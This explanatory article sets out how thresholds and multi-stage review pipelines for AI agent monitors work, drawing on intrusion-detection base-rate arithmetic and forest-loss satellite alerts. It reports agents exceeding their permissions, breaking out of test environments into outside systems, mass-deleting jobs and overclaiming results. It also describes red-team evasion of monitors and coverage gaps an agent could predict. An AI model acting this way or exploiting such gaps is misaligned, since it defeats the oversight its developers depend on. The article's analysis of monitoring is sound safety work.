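# Setting Alert Thresholds for AI Agent Monitors When Human Review Is Scarce, with Evidence from Forest-Loss Alerts

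## What an alert system does and how its errors are named

An alert system sorts a stream of cases too large for people to examine one by one. It scores each case and passes those above a threshold to someone who can investigate. Banks use such systems to find fraudulent payments. AI developers now use them to check the work of their own AI agents, and governments and conservation groups have used them for more than a decade to find newly cleared forest in satellite images. Someone has to choose the threshold for each system. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms, which can overwhelm the investigators.

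### Agents, transcripts and monitors

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a computer, edit files, fetch web pages or fill in forms, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The model works in a loop in which it writes reasoning, issues an instruction to a tool (a "tool call"), receives the output and reasons again, sometimes for many hours. A transcript is the record of one session, including its prompts, visible reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

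A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that scores transcripts or parts of them for misbehaviour. A transcript that scores above the threshold becomes a flag. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, human reviewers at the leading companies then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

Much of the misbehaviour that developers have reported looks like excessive zeal. Some of it involves working around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that a token or a fee was meant to protect. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Agents can also be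 destructive. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview reports two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Agents also falsely report success. The same update lists overclaimed research results among the mistakes that staff have learned to expect, and reports that monitoring found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

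Developers also worry that a model might deliberately sabotage safety research or plant hidden weaknesses in code, which would be worse than recklessness. Anthropic found no evidence of such hidden aims in Mythos Preview. The monitors therefore have to catch both recklessness and deliberate sabotage, but while their designers have real examples of recklessness, they must rely largely on invented examples of sabotage.

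### Blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can step in before an action takes effect or examine it later. Later review is usually called offline or asynchronous monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a blocking classifier for test environments. When it detects an agent trying to escape, it stops the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before Anthropic built this classifier, it had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

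The choice between blocking an action and reviewing it later depends largely on whether anyone can undo the damage. Anthropic argues that later review is adequate when staff can reverse the consequences, or when the harm is small compared with the value of learning that a model misbehaves. It calls later review "an unsuitable mitigation" for unrecoverable actions. False alarms also have different effects. A false alarm from a blocking monitor immediately halts legitimate work, while one in later review takes some of a reviewer's time, so there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit both.

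There is a little evidence on how live blocking monitors compare with offline ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of whether its current monitors would have caught four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while its new offline monitors would have missed one of the four incidents. This is a weak test of the blocking monitors, since Anthropic built them in response to incidents of exactly this kind.

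OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), its layered monitoring is meant to let responders intervene before incidents escalate. Review after an agent's first bad action can therefore still prevent harm if it comes before the last one.

### How a forest-loss alert works

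Forest-loss alerts concern trees that are already down, because satellites cannot block clearing. *GLAD Deforestation Alerts, Explained* (Weisse and Pickens, 2020) describes one widely used system. NASA's Landsat satellites photograph every place on Earth roughly every eight days. Software compares each 30-by-30-metre pixel in the newest image with historical data for the same spot and issues an alert where it detects a disturbance in the canopy. Haze or corrupt data can look like missing trees in a single image, so the alert counts as unconfirmed until a later image also shows the loss.

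Then someone decides whether to investigate. The alert indicates that the canopy changed at a certain place, but not who changed it or whether they had permission. Fires, storms, landslides and routine plantation harvests all set off alerts. Users may look at recent high-quality images, check whether the spot is inside a protected area or a logging concession, or go there. Weisse and Pickens call the alerts "a starting point for further investigation" and advise following up before taking action against anyone.

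Four systems recur in the research on forest alerts:

- GLAD, from the University of Maryland, covers the tropics with 30-metre Landsat images. As Berger, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally?*, explain, a sister product called GLAD-S2 has used 10-metre images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites since 2021.
- RADD uses radar, which passes through cloud. Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert* gives its range as primary humid tropical forest, in 10-metre pixels, with a new observation every 6 to 12 days.
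- DETER is the alert service of Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, which started it in 2004 to guide the federal environmental enforcement agency, Ibama. Trained analysts outline the clearings on the images by eye.
- DIST-ALERT, from the University of Maryland and NASA, covers all vegetation worldwide every two to four days. According to Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*, it reports a 30-metre pixel that has lost more than 30% of its vegetation cover compared with the same period in the previous three years.

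Global Forest Watch is a public mapping platform that displays GLAD, RADD and DIST-ALERT together. In July 2026 it announced that it was becoming Global Nature Watch and that its alerts would continue as before (Global Forest Watch, 2026).

### Four outcomes and the names for them

Any alert system that sorts cases into two groups can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a monitor scores all 1,000 and flags 20.

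| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives, or misses) | 978 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The common measures of error are all fractions of these numbers and differ mainly in their denominators. Forest scientists use older terms from map-making for some of them.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example | Forest name |
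|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are truly positive, before any monitor has looked | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | Share of the area disturbed |
| Recall | Share of true cases that are flagged | 8 / 10 = 80% | Producer's accuracy; the other 20% is omission error |
| Precision | Share of flags that are true | 8 / 20 = 40% | User's accuracy; the other 60% is commission error |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that are flagged | 12 / 990 = 1.2% | Omission error of the undisturbed class |

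The forest names refer to the map's user and its producer. The user travels to the alerts and notices when precision is low, since six trips in ten are wasted in the example. The producer wants to know how much of the real clearing the map captured, which is recall.

The same 12 false alarms amount to 1.2% of the harmless transcripts and 60% of the flags, so calling either figure "the false positives" without naming the denominator is confusing. Wageningen University, for instance, reports 2% false positives and 5% false negatives for RADD in the Congo Basin. The 2% is a commission error, so about 98 in 100 of those alerts were real. It does not mean that the system raises an alert over 2% of intact forest, which would make false alerts far outnumber true ones. The 2% and 5% figures apply only to confirmed alerts and to disturbances larger than 0.2 hectares, although the system maps changes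 down to 0.1 hectares. They don't show how accurate the system is for the smallest clearings or for new alerts based on a single image.

AI developers' figures need the same care. Anthropic reported that one of its monitors flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic. That share covers both harmless and harmful traffic, so it is close to the false-positive rate only because almost all the traffic is harmless, and it doesn't measure precision. The same monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts with dangerous or scheming behaviour, but 87% of the cases in a harder benchmark. Both numbers are recall, which depends on the bad cases tested, so they are useful only to the extent that those cases resemble what agents really do.

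Anyone filling in the table must first decide what counts as a true case. An alert for trees flattened by a storm is correct for a scientist who maps disturbance but a false alarm for a ranger looking for illegal loggers. DIST-ALERT uses a broad definition. Matthew Hansen of the University of Maryland, who helped to develop it, described it to Mongabay as "basically an anomaly detector", and Sarah Carter of the World Resources Institute told the same outlet that without filtering "it's too much information". Similarly, whether an agent misbehaved by deleting a directory depends on what the user had asked for, and two reviewers may reasonably disagree.

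Recall also depends on the unit being counted. GLAD is deliberately conservative and misses many disturbed pixels. Weisse and Pickens defend this choice, arguing that most clearings cover a patch of pixels and that a few alerts within the patch are enough to prompt someone to look. Recall per clearing can therefore be high even when recall per pixel is low. Monitors have a similar advantage in long agent sessions. When Anthropic tested a monitor on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, it counted a conversation as caught if the monitor flagged at least one of the model's outputs, and the monitor almost always flagged several. This advantage disappears when the harm lies in a single action.

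Misses are the hardest of the four cells to count, because reviewers can sort the flagged cases into true and false, but nobody routinely opens the rest. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, for example, a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic later explained that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from agents that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for an outside investigator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

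### What the two problems share, and where they part

Alert systems look for rare events in very large volumes of data. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. These involved seven agent runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. That figure is a guide to the scale of the problem, but it is not a base rate for misbehaviour in general, because milder misbehaviour is more common and the search may have missed some cases. In forest monitoring, a million square kilometres contains about 1.1 billion Landsat pixels, and the satellites return to each one about every eight days. Most of those pixels have no forest loss to detect on most dates.

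By comparison, few people are available to investigate. In April 2026, Anthropic put its manual review at around 50 agent sessions a week, and a ranger can spend a whole day travelling to one alert. Delay also makes an investigation less useful. Weisse and Pickens recount that after fires in and around Indonesia's Berbak National Park in September and October 2019, cloud delayed most of the GLAD alerts until the following March to May, and a few until August. By then, a response cannot save the trees, and the people responsible may have moved on. An agent works faster than a logging crew, and a flaw it leaves in a shared codebase can spread into other software before anyone reads the transcript.

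These similarities make methods from one field worth trying in the other, but an agent might come to anticipate its monitor. A forest does not react to the satellite, although people who clear it illegally may try to avoid detection. When a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, attacked one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to test it, the monitor caught the best strategy about 0% of the time. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to find such a strategy unaided, but recall measured on clumsy or careless agents may still not hold for a determined one.

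Forest analysts can also establish the truth more easily. A clearing usually stays visible for months, and the next cloudless image will show whether the trees are gone. A transcript is finished when the session ends, and it may not contain what reviewers most want to know. In July 2026 Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the sessions with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

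## How flagged transcripts reach a human at two AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they monitor the agents that their own staff use. Anthropic has published more detail, including sampling rates and flag rates, and has acknowledged several things it has not tested. At both companies, an agent's action goes through a series of automated steps before a person judges it, and a real problem can be missed at any of them.

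### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two first-stage monitors that the company ran in April 2026, both using its model Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only completions, where a completion is whatever the agent's model writes in a single turn, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which includes the user's request and the output of the agent's tools. How much of the traffic each monitor reads depends mainly on the scaffold, the program that runs the agent's loop.

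| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Exchanges from the most common scaffolds in which the agent takes an action | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
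| An extra sample of all traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |

Anthropic samples individual exchanges at a rate of 25%, and a long session contains many of them. If it draws each one independently, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of *n* eligible exchanges is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 25% for one exchange, 76% for five and 94% for ten. An agent's prompt usually includes the earlier steps of the session, so even one sampled exchange can show the monitor much of what came before. Coverage is weakest at the end of a session, because no later prompt will include a harmful act in the last exchange. This monitor has only a 25% chance of reading that exchange unless the completion-only monitor flags it first.

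At 0.2%, the same calculation gives a ten-exchange session only about a 2% chance of any attention. A session would need about 350 exchanges to reach a 50% chance.

The monitors covered most internal users, but not reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or most evaluations, for which Anthropic had other checks. Anthropic also acknowledges that an agent aware enough of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but it withholds the details. Its models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess, so Anthropic treats the gaps as a fixed reduction in recall rather than something a model would exploit. This assumption becomes less reasonable as models get better at guessing.

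### From a flag to a reader

The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. The prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 0.3% at first, and 1% after Anthropic let it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The 0.3% and 1% rates come from different periods, so part of the rise may reflect a change in what staff used their agents for.

The extra flags improved recall somewhat. The METR staff member who attacked the system tried ten types of medium-effort evasion. Five largely failed against the older version of the monitor, and the equivalent of seven and a half failed against the newer one. This comparison favors the newer version because the tester developed most of the attacks against the older one.

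The flags then go through automated filters for common sources of false alarms. For the prompt-and-completion monitor, this second stage removes 95% of the flags. A "hierarchical" summariser condenses the rest, which generally means that a model summarises small pieces and then summarises the summaries. About 30 transcript summaries a week reach a researcher this way. Across both monitors, Anthropic's researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week.

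If a transcript looks worrying, the researcher reports it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to spend on it. They may reverse the damage, search for similar cases, patch a security hole or change the next model's training. Anthropic is more likely to assemble a proper team for a major problem than for a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. It has not evaluated how well these investigations work. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment, but says they may not reliably catch subtler forms where the evidence is ambiguous.

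### What had changed by August

Anthropic published its next full risk report in August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the prompt-and-completion monitor had moved to Claude Opus 4.8, while the completion-only monitor stayed on Opus 4.6. The main sampling rates were the same as in April, although Anthropic now described the 0.02% sample as inconsistent. About half of the text that passed through agent scaffolds reached the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point.

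People were still reading roughly 50 transcripts a week. By then, some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to figures Apollo Research took from the company.

The August report also contains failures that no threshold could have prevented, because the monitors covered little or none of the relevant traffic. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring did not cover it. The agent started other agents, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of it from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. ai.rud.is points out that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment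 risk rating from "very low" to "low" all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Anthropic argues for a low rating partly on the grounds that monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour in its logs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the company had failed to notice three break-ins by its own models until events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. The objection is fair, but it concerns the monitors' coverage more than their quality, because the break-ins happened in evaluations. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but it did not announce any additional reviewers.

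### OpenAI's monitor

*How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, by Marcus Williams and colleagues, described OpenAI's system in March 2026. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most capable model, and it read the full transcript of each session. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not sample. It reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with the rest coming mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

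OpenAI's monitor assigns a severity level, and the more severe cases go to people. IT Brief UK reports that it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI passed these to its safety oversight and security incident teams. None of the real sessions reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

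OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, so the two companies were asking people to look at roughly the same number of cases. Many of OpenAI's alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so ordinary work produced fewer than 46 a week. Anthropic flags broadly and then discards most flags, whereas OpenAI's monitor does much of the sorting when it assigns a severity. If the monitor rates a serious case as minor, the case may never reach the people who would have recognised it, and a bad filter at Anthropic would have the same effect.

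The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would detect behaviour that warranted one. OpenAI's main evidence that it would is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have escaped notice. This is a useful minimum test, but employees report only what they happen to see, and the top level is meant for behaviour that an agent might hide from them.

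OpenAI says it sends higher-severity cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes, with the verdict coming later. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They question whether 30 minutes is fast enough given how quickly agents act, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes to a company's code. They did not measure either at a real company.

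Monitoring can also cover nearly all of one category of traffic and none of another. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that monitoring missed the incident because the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. The 99.9% figure was correct for coding traffic but did not cover evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

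Transcripts can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because test environments had been reset or had shut down early.

Outside analysts were still using OpenAI's March figures in November. For long-running agents, OpenAI has also described a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This spreads the reviewing across everyone who runs an agent instead of relying on a small central team. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of past cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

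### How small a share people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, estimates what share of AI activity reaches human reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, it estimates that roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which people read at most about one in a million (0.0001%). At OpenAI, it estimates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions are escalated for review.

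Apollo's estimate for Anthropic takes the number of flags from an Anthropic publication on measuring the pace of AI development and the number of reviews from the August risk report. The two figures may not cover the same weeks or count the same things. The flag rate of 0.1% to 0.2% is also well below the 1% and 1.2% that Anthropic gave in April, possibly because the April rates count only traffic that a monitor had read, while Apollo's denominator includes transcripts that no monitor sampled. The estimate shows the order of magnitude but is too rough to support a comparison between the two companies, which may also define a transcript differently.

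If the 95% filter from April applied to all 100,000 flags, about 5,000 would remain. Reducing those to 50 means dropping 99 out of every 100. The summariser and whatever else selects the most concerning cases must make that cut, and Anthropic has published much less about it than about its first-stage monitors.

Nearly all of the traffic is harmless and people would gain little by reading it, so a tiny human share is not a failure in itself. The process works if the few transcripts people do read include the ones they needed to see.

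### How recall shrinks along the chain

A true case has to survive every stage to do any good, so the recall of the whole system is the product of the recall at each stage. Suppose that the first-stage monitor flags 87% of the true cases, the second stage passes on 80% of those, and the reader recognises 90% of what arrives:

0.87 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.63

The system loses 37 of every 100 true cases, even though each stage passes on at least 80% of those it receives. The 87% matches what Anthropic's current monitor scored on some of its harder constructed tests, the 80% comes from a small trial of the second stage, and the 90% is an assumption. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages.

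Evidence from a different review process suggests that the last factor is below 100%. Anthropic reviews the environments in which it trains its models, and it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. As a result, the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

The multiplication should also include coverage, the share of true cases that the monitors check. If they checked only half, the 63% would fall to 31%.

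Multiplying the stages' recalls gives the exact overall recall only if each stage's recall is measured on the cases that reach it. If the stages were tested separately on different sets of cases, the product may be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are obvious and 20 are subtle, and two stages each catch all of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. Each stage has a recall of 80%, so the product is 64%, but together they catch 80%, because the second stage misses only cases that the first has already missed. The product is therefore too low when stages tend to miss the same cases. Easy test cases have the opposite effect, because they inflate the measured recall of every stage.

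Anthropic's first stage is partly protected against missed cases because its two monitors run in parallel, and one may catch a case that the other misses. If each caught 70% of cases and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. In April, though, both monitors ran on the same model, so they might well have missed the same cases.

### Four out of five

The 80% in the example comes from the one test of the second stage that Anthropic described in April. Staff took five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which people had imitated a misbehaving agent, and mixed them into a day of real traffic. The second stage surfaced four of them.

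Five cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from about 28% to 99%. The lower end is the recall at which a system would surface four or more of five cases only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the recall at which it would surface four or fewer equally rarely. Using these limits in the chain above, with the other two factors unchanged, gives an overall recall between 22% and 78%. If Anthropic had planted 100 transcripts and the second stage had surfaced 80, the interval for that stage would have been about 71% to 87%.

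The interval also accounts only for chance error from a small sample. It relies on the assumption that the planted transcripts resemble the cases that matter, and people made all five in a single exercise. Anthropic did not run a full test of the pipeline on transcripts built to evade it, or a similar test of the second stage that handles flags from the completion-only monitor.

Anthropic reports that the whole pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took while staff were using it. This shows that the pipeline can work from end to end, but its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many such actions there were.

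Anthropic says that it regularly updates the exact filters in the second stage without evaluating the effect on recall, so even a precise result would soon have been out of date. When researchers add a filter to remove a recurring type of false alarm, the queue gets shorter within the week. It also gets shorter if the filter removes true cases, and reviewers can't tell the difference by looking at the queue. The four-out-of-five result describes the filters in place on the day of the test and may be a poor guide to later ones.

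Anthropic's main answer to imperfect recall is that catching one attack may be enough. With 63% recall per attempt and independent misses, a system would catch at least one of three attempts about 95% of the time. Anthropic expects that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once. It supports this with a calculation about a model that attacks at random, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. Over many opportunities, such a model would have a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once, and a 26% chance of attacking more than once.

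Anthropic adds the first and last of these figures together and concludes that the chance of a lone attack is below 50%. This is a fair way to assess the overall risk, since a model that never attacks does no harm, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks will do so repeatedly. Among the runs with any attack, 58% contain only one, and the proportion rises as attacks become rarer, so the system may get only one chance to catch the rarest misbehaviour.

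Repeated attempts also help less when the misses have a common cause. A filter that discards one harmful action as unimportant will probably discard similar ones. The first stage flagged both of Mythos Preview's mass deletions, but the second stage dropped them.

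## Base rates: why most flags are false when misbehaviour is rare

Anthropic's filters discard 95% of one monitor's flags before anyone reads them, because most look like false alarms. Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. There are then so many more harmless transcripts than harmful ones that a monitor can flag only a small fraction of the harmless ones and still raise more false alarms than true ones.

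### From base rate to precision

Suppose a monitor scores N transcripts. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. The Nπ bad transcripts produce Nπr true flags, and the N(1 − π) harmless ones produce N(1 − π)f false flags. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Bayes' rule converts the probability that the monitor flags a bad transcript into the probability that a flagged transcript is bad. Treating the two as the same ignores how rare bad transcripts are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

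If 100 of a million transcripts are bad, a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. The number of false flags depends on how often it errs on the other 999,900.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

With a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, but only one in 112 flags is a real case. A team that read 50 randomly chosen flags a week would find a real case about every two weeks and would need almost four years to read every flag.

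Better recall would hardly help. The odds that a flagged transcript is bad equal the odds before monitoring, here 1 to 9,999, multiplied by recall divided by the false-positive rate (r/f). Raising recall from 90% to the maximum of 100% would multiply those odds by only 1.11, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.001% would multiply them by 1,000.

The same monitor's precision also changes with how common the misbehaviour is. If a better-behaved model produced only 10 bad transcripts in a million, the precision of a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would fall from 47% to 8%. If 2% of transcripts contained a more common fault, such as overstated results, about 65% of the flags from a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for that fault would be correct. A precision figure therefore applies only to the kind of misbehaviour and the stream of traffic it was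 calculated for.

### The false-positive rate that a wanted precision requires

Someone who knows what precision the reviewers need can turn the formula round. For a wanted precision p,

f = πr(1 − p) / ((1 − π)p)

In the million-transcript example, a monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its flags to be true, and about 0.001% for nine in ten.

The same calculation works for forests, with area in place of transcripts. *Inter-comparison of optical and SAR-based forest disturbance warning systems in the Amazon* (Doblas Prieto, Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.36% of the forest was cleared in 2020 in a study area in Acre, Brazil, and 0.04% in one on the border of French Guiana and Suriname. For 90% precision at 90% recall, an alert system needs a false-positive rate of about 0.036% in Acre and 0.004% on the border. Each figure is a tenth of the clearing rate because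 false alarms then cover as much land as missed clearings, which are a tenth of the cleared area. The border area has about 11,700 square kilometres of forest, so the system could wrongly flag less than half a square kilometre in a year. Such rates are within reach, since false alarms from the RADD alert system covered only about 0.01% of the land across all four of the study's areas.

Some monitors cannot reach the required false-positive rate at any threshold. Language models often give coarse scores, such as 1 to 10. If 1% of harmless transcripts receive the top score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports an extreme case among monitors for agents that had obeyed a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. One monitor judged the content of the whole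 conversation instead of the agent's own actions. The harmless test cases also contained the planted instruction, which the agent had refused, and the monitor's false-positive rate never fell below 63%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

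With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces that only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

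Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises intrusions. In the published test results he examined, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required, although a few came close. He warned that those few results might not hold in real use, partly because one major test had varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the background traffic.

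The arithmetic carries over to transcripts unchanged. His assumptions about the people and the data around it carry over less well.

He pictured one officer, probably with other duties, who receives every alarm directly. AI developers put further automated stages between the monitor and the reviewer, and each stage starts from a higher base rate of misbehaviour than the one before. In the million-transcript example with a 1% false-positive rate, 0.9% of the flagged transcripts are bad, which is about 90 times the share in the original traffic. A first stage with very low precision can therefore be useful if the next stage is accurate and cheap to run, since precision matters to reviewers only for the flags that reach them.

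Axelsson also believed that the officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on research about operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships.

He expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would log more data but intrusions would not increase as fast. With agents, each additional session is another opportunity for misbehaviour, so the base rate need not fall as traffic grows. Even so, ten times the traffic at the same base rate brings ten times as many false flags, and a team of fixed size will read a smaller share of them.

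He acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, and he treated all intrusions as one kind of event, all equally hard to detect. Both simplifications are more serious for agents, because their misbehaviour ranges from overclaiming to breaking into outside systems, and the base rates of these behaviours may differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Errors per step and errors per transcript

Axelsson described a further difficulty, the "unit of analysis problem". He fixed his unit at ten audit records but acknowledged that different detectors and intrusions call for different units. An agent monitor can judge a whole transcript or each step separately, and the same error rate has very different effects in the two cases because a transcript can contain many steps.

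Suppose a monitor checks each of n steps, and a transcript becomes a flag if any step passes the threshold. If f is now the false-positive rate per step and the errors are independent, a harmless transcript gets through without a flag with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The monitor flags it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1% for a transcript of 10 steps, 9.5% for 100 steps and 39% for 500. To keep that chance down to 0.01% for a 100-step transcript, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in a million.

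In practice the errors are likely to be correlated. A monitor that mistakes a legitimate security project for an attack may flag dozens of steps in the same session, concentrating its errors in a few transcripts. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags either every step of a harmless transcript or none, the rate per transcript equals the rate per step. For 100 steps and a per-step rate of 0.1%, the per-transcript rate could therefore be anywhere between 0.1% and 9.5%. The only way to find out is to count errors per transcript, as Pramod and colleagues do even though their monitors run message by message.

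Flagging a transcript if any one step looks suspicious improves recall when misbehaviour continues over several steps, but every harmless step adds to the risk of a false alarm.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures the effect on AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. At each step, AlignmentCheck asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set, and a single yes flags the whole session. Using the open model Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones on one benchmark, and 85% and 22% on another. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 9.6% of flagged sessions would be hijacked at the first benchmark's rates, and 7.3% at the second's.

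A stronger model did not reliably solve the problem. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions on the first benchmark, which would give 32% precision at the same attack rate. On the second benchmark it flagged 31%, which would give a precision of about 5%.

### Why benchmark scores say little about precision in use

Researchers fill benchmarks with misbehaviour because they need enough bad cases to measure recall. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. Precision measured on these benchmarks does not apply to traffic in which misbehaviour is rare.

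*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contains one misbehaving and one harmless response to the same task, so the base rate of misbehaviour is exactly 50%. The misbehaviour falls into three categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and "specification gaming", in which a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of solving it.

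Much of the misbehaviour had to be provoked. For sycophancy, the researchers added a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without the cue but switched when it was added. For specification gaming, they built exploitable shortcuts into the tasks and kept a response only if two experts agreed that the model had strategically gamed the task. This selection makes the labels unusually trustworthy, but the mix of cases reflects what the researchers could elicit and verify rather than what agents do most often.

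Yang and colleagues tested 22 models and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). They also fine-tuned a small open model on examples of insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, the model's miss rate fell from 59% to zero, and its false-alarm rate was 3%.

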